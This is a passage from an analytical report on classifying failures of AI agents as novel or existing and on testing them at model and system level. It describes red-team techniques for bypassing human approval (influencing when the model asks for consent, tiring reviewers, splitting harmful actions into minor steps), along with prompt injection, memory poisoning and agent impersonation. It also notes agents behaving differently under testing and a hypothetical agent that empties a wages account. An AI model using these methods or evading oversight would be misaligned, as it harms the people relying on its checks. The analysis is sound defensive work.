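Loss of data provenance is harder to classify as new or inherited. Suppose the payment assistant reads a salary from the payroll, saves it to memory without its "confidential" label, and later includes it in an email. The label could also have been lost when the data was passed to another agent, so removing only the memory wouldn't end the failure. Someone who copies the figure into a chatbot by hand can at least see the label first. This failure seems newer than allocation harm when agents are compared with chatbots, but it is ordinary in older data systems.

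Microsoft's two definitions don't quite settle such cases because they use different baselines. A novel failure must be absent from non-agentic *generative* systems, while an existing one has already appeared in other AI systems, a broader class. Losing a record's labels could fit both definitions, because an older AI system that passes records automatically from one program to the next can lose them, while a plain chatbot has no such handoffs.

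The most surprising result is that the bypass of human approval, the failure that Microsoft's red team exploited most consistently, is arguably new by the baseline in Microsoft's definition of "novel". A plain chatbot takes no actions, so it has no approval step to bypass. Some older AI systems did have approval steps, such as programs that recommend loans for an officer to sign off.

### How the wording changes the result

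A weakness of the removal test is that it can classify any failure as new or old, depending on how narrowly one describes the failure. "One agent poses as another" can't happen without agents. But the same failure can be described as "a system accepts a sender's claimed identity without proof", which also happens when a chatbot believes a user who says he is the administrator.

The broad description is more useful for choosing a remedy, because both the chatbot and the team of agents need a reliable way to check identity. But a tester needs the narrow one to know what message to forge and which agent to send it to.

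For an existing failure, one can instead ask how much removing each part of the agent reduces the harm. In the earlier invented example, the payment agent's expected harm was 15H a month. Its checks missed half of ten errors, and each uncaught error affected three decisions because the agent reused its results. Removing the memory limits each error to one decision and cuts the harm to 5H. If the company also removes the payment tool, a clerk makes the payments and catches 95% of the ten errors, which reduces the harm to 0.5H.

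Removing the payment tool first instead reduces the harm from 15H to 1.5H, and removing the memory then saves only another 1H. Memory seems responsible for 10H of the harm when it is removed first, but only 1H when it is removed second. Both figures are correct, because the two causes multiply each other and memory therefore has no fixed share of the harm. A company that can't remove both parts should compare the total harm that remains after removing each one.

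Researchers could run this comparison on real agents by switching tools, memory and other agents on and off, which gives eight versions of the same system. The results would show which failures depend on which parts, and whether combining two parts makes failures worse than one would expect from each alone. The six agencies recommend testing agents with and without other agents present, and with different tools, models and levels of autonomy.

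### Classifications that ignore novelty

A company can sort agent failures without asking whether they are new. One such failure is the payment that went wrong because a summary shortened "approved, pending bank check" to "approved".

The six agencies group risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The mistaken payment would be a structural failure, since it arose from how the agents were connected. It could also become an accountability failure if the logs didn't show where the condition disappeared. These headings help a company decide who should deal with a problem. An identity team can handle excessive privileges, for example, while the people who designed the workflow look at its structure.

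*AgentDoG* separates failures of behaviour from failures of output. The payment counts as a failure of behaviour because nothing the agents wrote was offensive or dangerous in itself, so an investigator would start with the record of actions. But the two are not always easy to separate. In Lynch and colleagues' labelling experiment, the model only wrote a word, yet that word could have changed how developers trained future models.

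*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* sorts faults by type, symptom and root cause. In the mistaken payment, the fault is a condition lost from a message, the symptom is money in the wrong account, and the root cause is that the developers let a model rewrite the conditions for payment. This distinction is useful because monitoring software usually detects symptoms, but a lasting repair has to address the cause. Blocking that account would stop the symptom for one supplier but leave the others exposed.

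Unlike Microsoft's list, all three schemes have room for an honest misunderstanding of this kind.

Some companies need only a rough ranking of what could go wrong. Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, had an agent handle its internal IT requests. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

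| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, status inquiries | Resolve them with the user, subject to an audit every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, live software releases | Nothing |

None of the three questions is about novelty, so Dayos would treat an irreversible mistake the same way whether it came from a hallucination or a new kind of failure. This is the company's own account, though, and it gives no error rates to show how well the sorting worked.

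The one advantage of a classification by novelty over these schemes is that a company that already tests its chatbot can use it to see which tests it lacks when it starts to use agents. This works only if the company's chatbot resembles Microsoft's baseline. If the chatbot already has a memory and a search tool, the company may already test for some of the supposedly new failures. If the company never tested the chatbot for injection, it also lacks tests for some of the old failures.

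### What a test of the model can find

A model test examines a model's response to some text, while a system-level test runs the whole agent with its tools, memory and partners. Model tests cost less and make it easier to compare models, but they can't show what happens when other parts of the system act on the response.

| Failure | What a model test can show | What needs a system-level test | Most promising repair |
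|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | How often the model invents a fact | Whether a check stops the resulting payment | A better model, with reliable records to consult |
| Harms of allocation | Whether the model favours some people in matched requests | Who gets the good meeting times over several months | A fixed rule for whose needs come first |
| Indirect prompt injection | How often the model follows a planted instruction | How much damage the instruction can do | Narrower permissions |
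| Memory poisoning | Whether the model obeys a false memory | Whether the system stores the memory and retrieves it later | Limits on what can write to memory |
| Bypass of human approval | Whether the model describes its actions accurately | Whether every risky action waits for informed consent | An approval step that ordinary software triggers |
| Loss of data provenance | Very little | Whether a label survives each handoff | Software that keeps labels attached to data |
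| Agent impersonation | Whether the model believes a false name | Whether the system acts on an unverified message | A team design with verified identities |
| Miscoordination | Whether the model understands a single message | Whether two agents pay the same invoice | A team design that locks each invoice while one agent handles it |

Microsoft names three problems that testing the model alone won't reveal: attacks that bypass approval without any human interaction, inter-agent trust escalation, and session context contamination. The first falls under a failure on the "existing" list, while trust escalation fits the definition of "novel". So a company can't use the labels to decide which failures it can test for on the model alone.

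Model tests can still reveal more about agents than the table might suggest. In Jaipersaud and Creager's study, a model's one-token choice almost perfectly predicted the tool call that followed. A bad result in a model test is a good reason to expect trouble from the agent. But the agent may also fail where the model did well, because it may read worse material, remember it for longer and have more access than the test assumed.

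System-level tests also have limits. IMDA points out that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of five agents can respond to a situation in four ways, there are 1,024 combinations. When some of the agents belong to other companies, a tester may be unable to inspect them or even know when they change. The six agencies add that agents may behave differently when being tested, which affects both kinds of test.

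A better model is the most direct remedy for hallucination, but it does little about a missing signature. Narrower permissions limit the damage from many failures, old and new, without making any of them less frequent. Redesigning a team of agents helps with impersonation and miscoordination, but is of no use to a company with a single agent. Several respondents to CAISI, including Perplexity and the security company CrowdStrike, argued that every agent needs at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. Such rules would help with both old and new failures, because they apply regardless of why the model proposed a harmful action.

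### Does "existing" make people complacent?

Microsoft's red team relied heavily on two existing failures, the bypass of human approval and prompt injection. A security team with little time would therefore be mistaken to begin with the failures Microsoft lists as "novel" on the assumption that its defences already cover the others.

The red team bypassed approval in ways that show why older defences may not be enough. In some systems, the model decided when to ask for consent, so the red team could influence that decision. If a model asks before 95% of risky actions and an attacker makes 20 independent attempts, there is a 64% chance that at least one goes ahead without a request (1 − 0.95^20). The red team also tired people out with frequent requests, and split harmful actions into steps that each seemed too minor to need review.

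Microsoft now recommends that software trigger the approval step under fixed conditions and break combined actions into parts before showing them to a person. It also suggests watching for unusual numbers of requests. A company that copied its approval step from an older system might have none of these protections.

These results show that existing failures are dangerous in agents, but not that they are more dangerous than novel ones. Microsoft reports frequencies only in words and doesn't say how many of the systems it tested had more than one agent. Suppose a red team tests 90 single agents and 10 multi-agent systems. It bypasses approval in 60 of the 100 systems and impersonates an agent in eight of the 10 multi-agent systems. The red team would record far more approval bypasses, but impersonation would have worked in 80% of the systems where it was possible.

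Microsoft defines an "existing" failure as one that becomes more important in agents, but people who see the word in a table without its definition may worry less about these failures than they should. "Amplified" would be a better label, and Microsoft's own announcement of version 2.0 describes these failures as "materially amplified". Its list of urgent actions also includes one on human approval, alongside those on supply chains, agent identity and the seven added failures.

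No one seems to have measured whether the label affects what companies do. A researcher could give two groups of security teams the same list of failures, show the labels to only one group, and ask each team to divide a testing budget. If the teams that saw the labels spent less on injection and approval, that would be some evidence for the objection.

The word "novel" can also mislead. A company that believes agents need entirely new defences may wait for new standards and neglect limited permissions and separate accounts, which it could set up immediately. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that such standards can cause problems too, because a voluntary NIST standard tends to become a requirement in practice through government contracts, insurance and negligence cases. If NIST chose one company's design for agent identity, that company could gain a lasting advantage over its competitors.

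In some cases, though, the old rules don't fit. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told CAISI that the US government's definitions of a security incident don't suit an authorised agent that causes harm. If the payment assistant empties the wages account to pay suppliers on time, nobody has broken in, stolen a password or exceeded a permission. A company that reports only break-ins might never report what happened.
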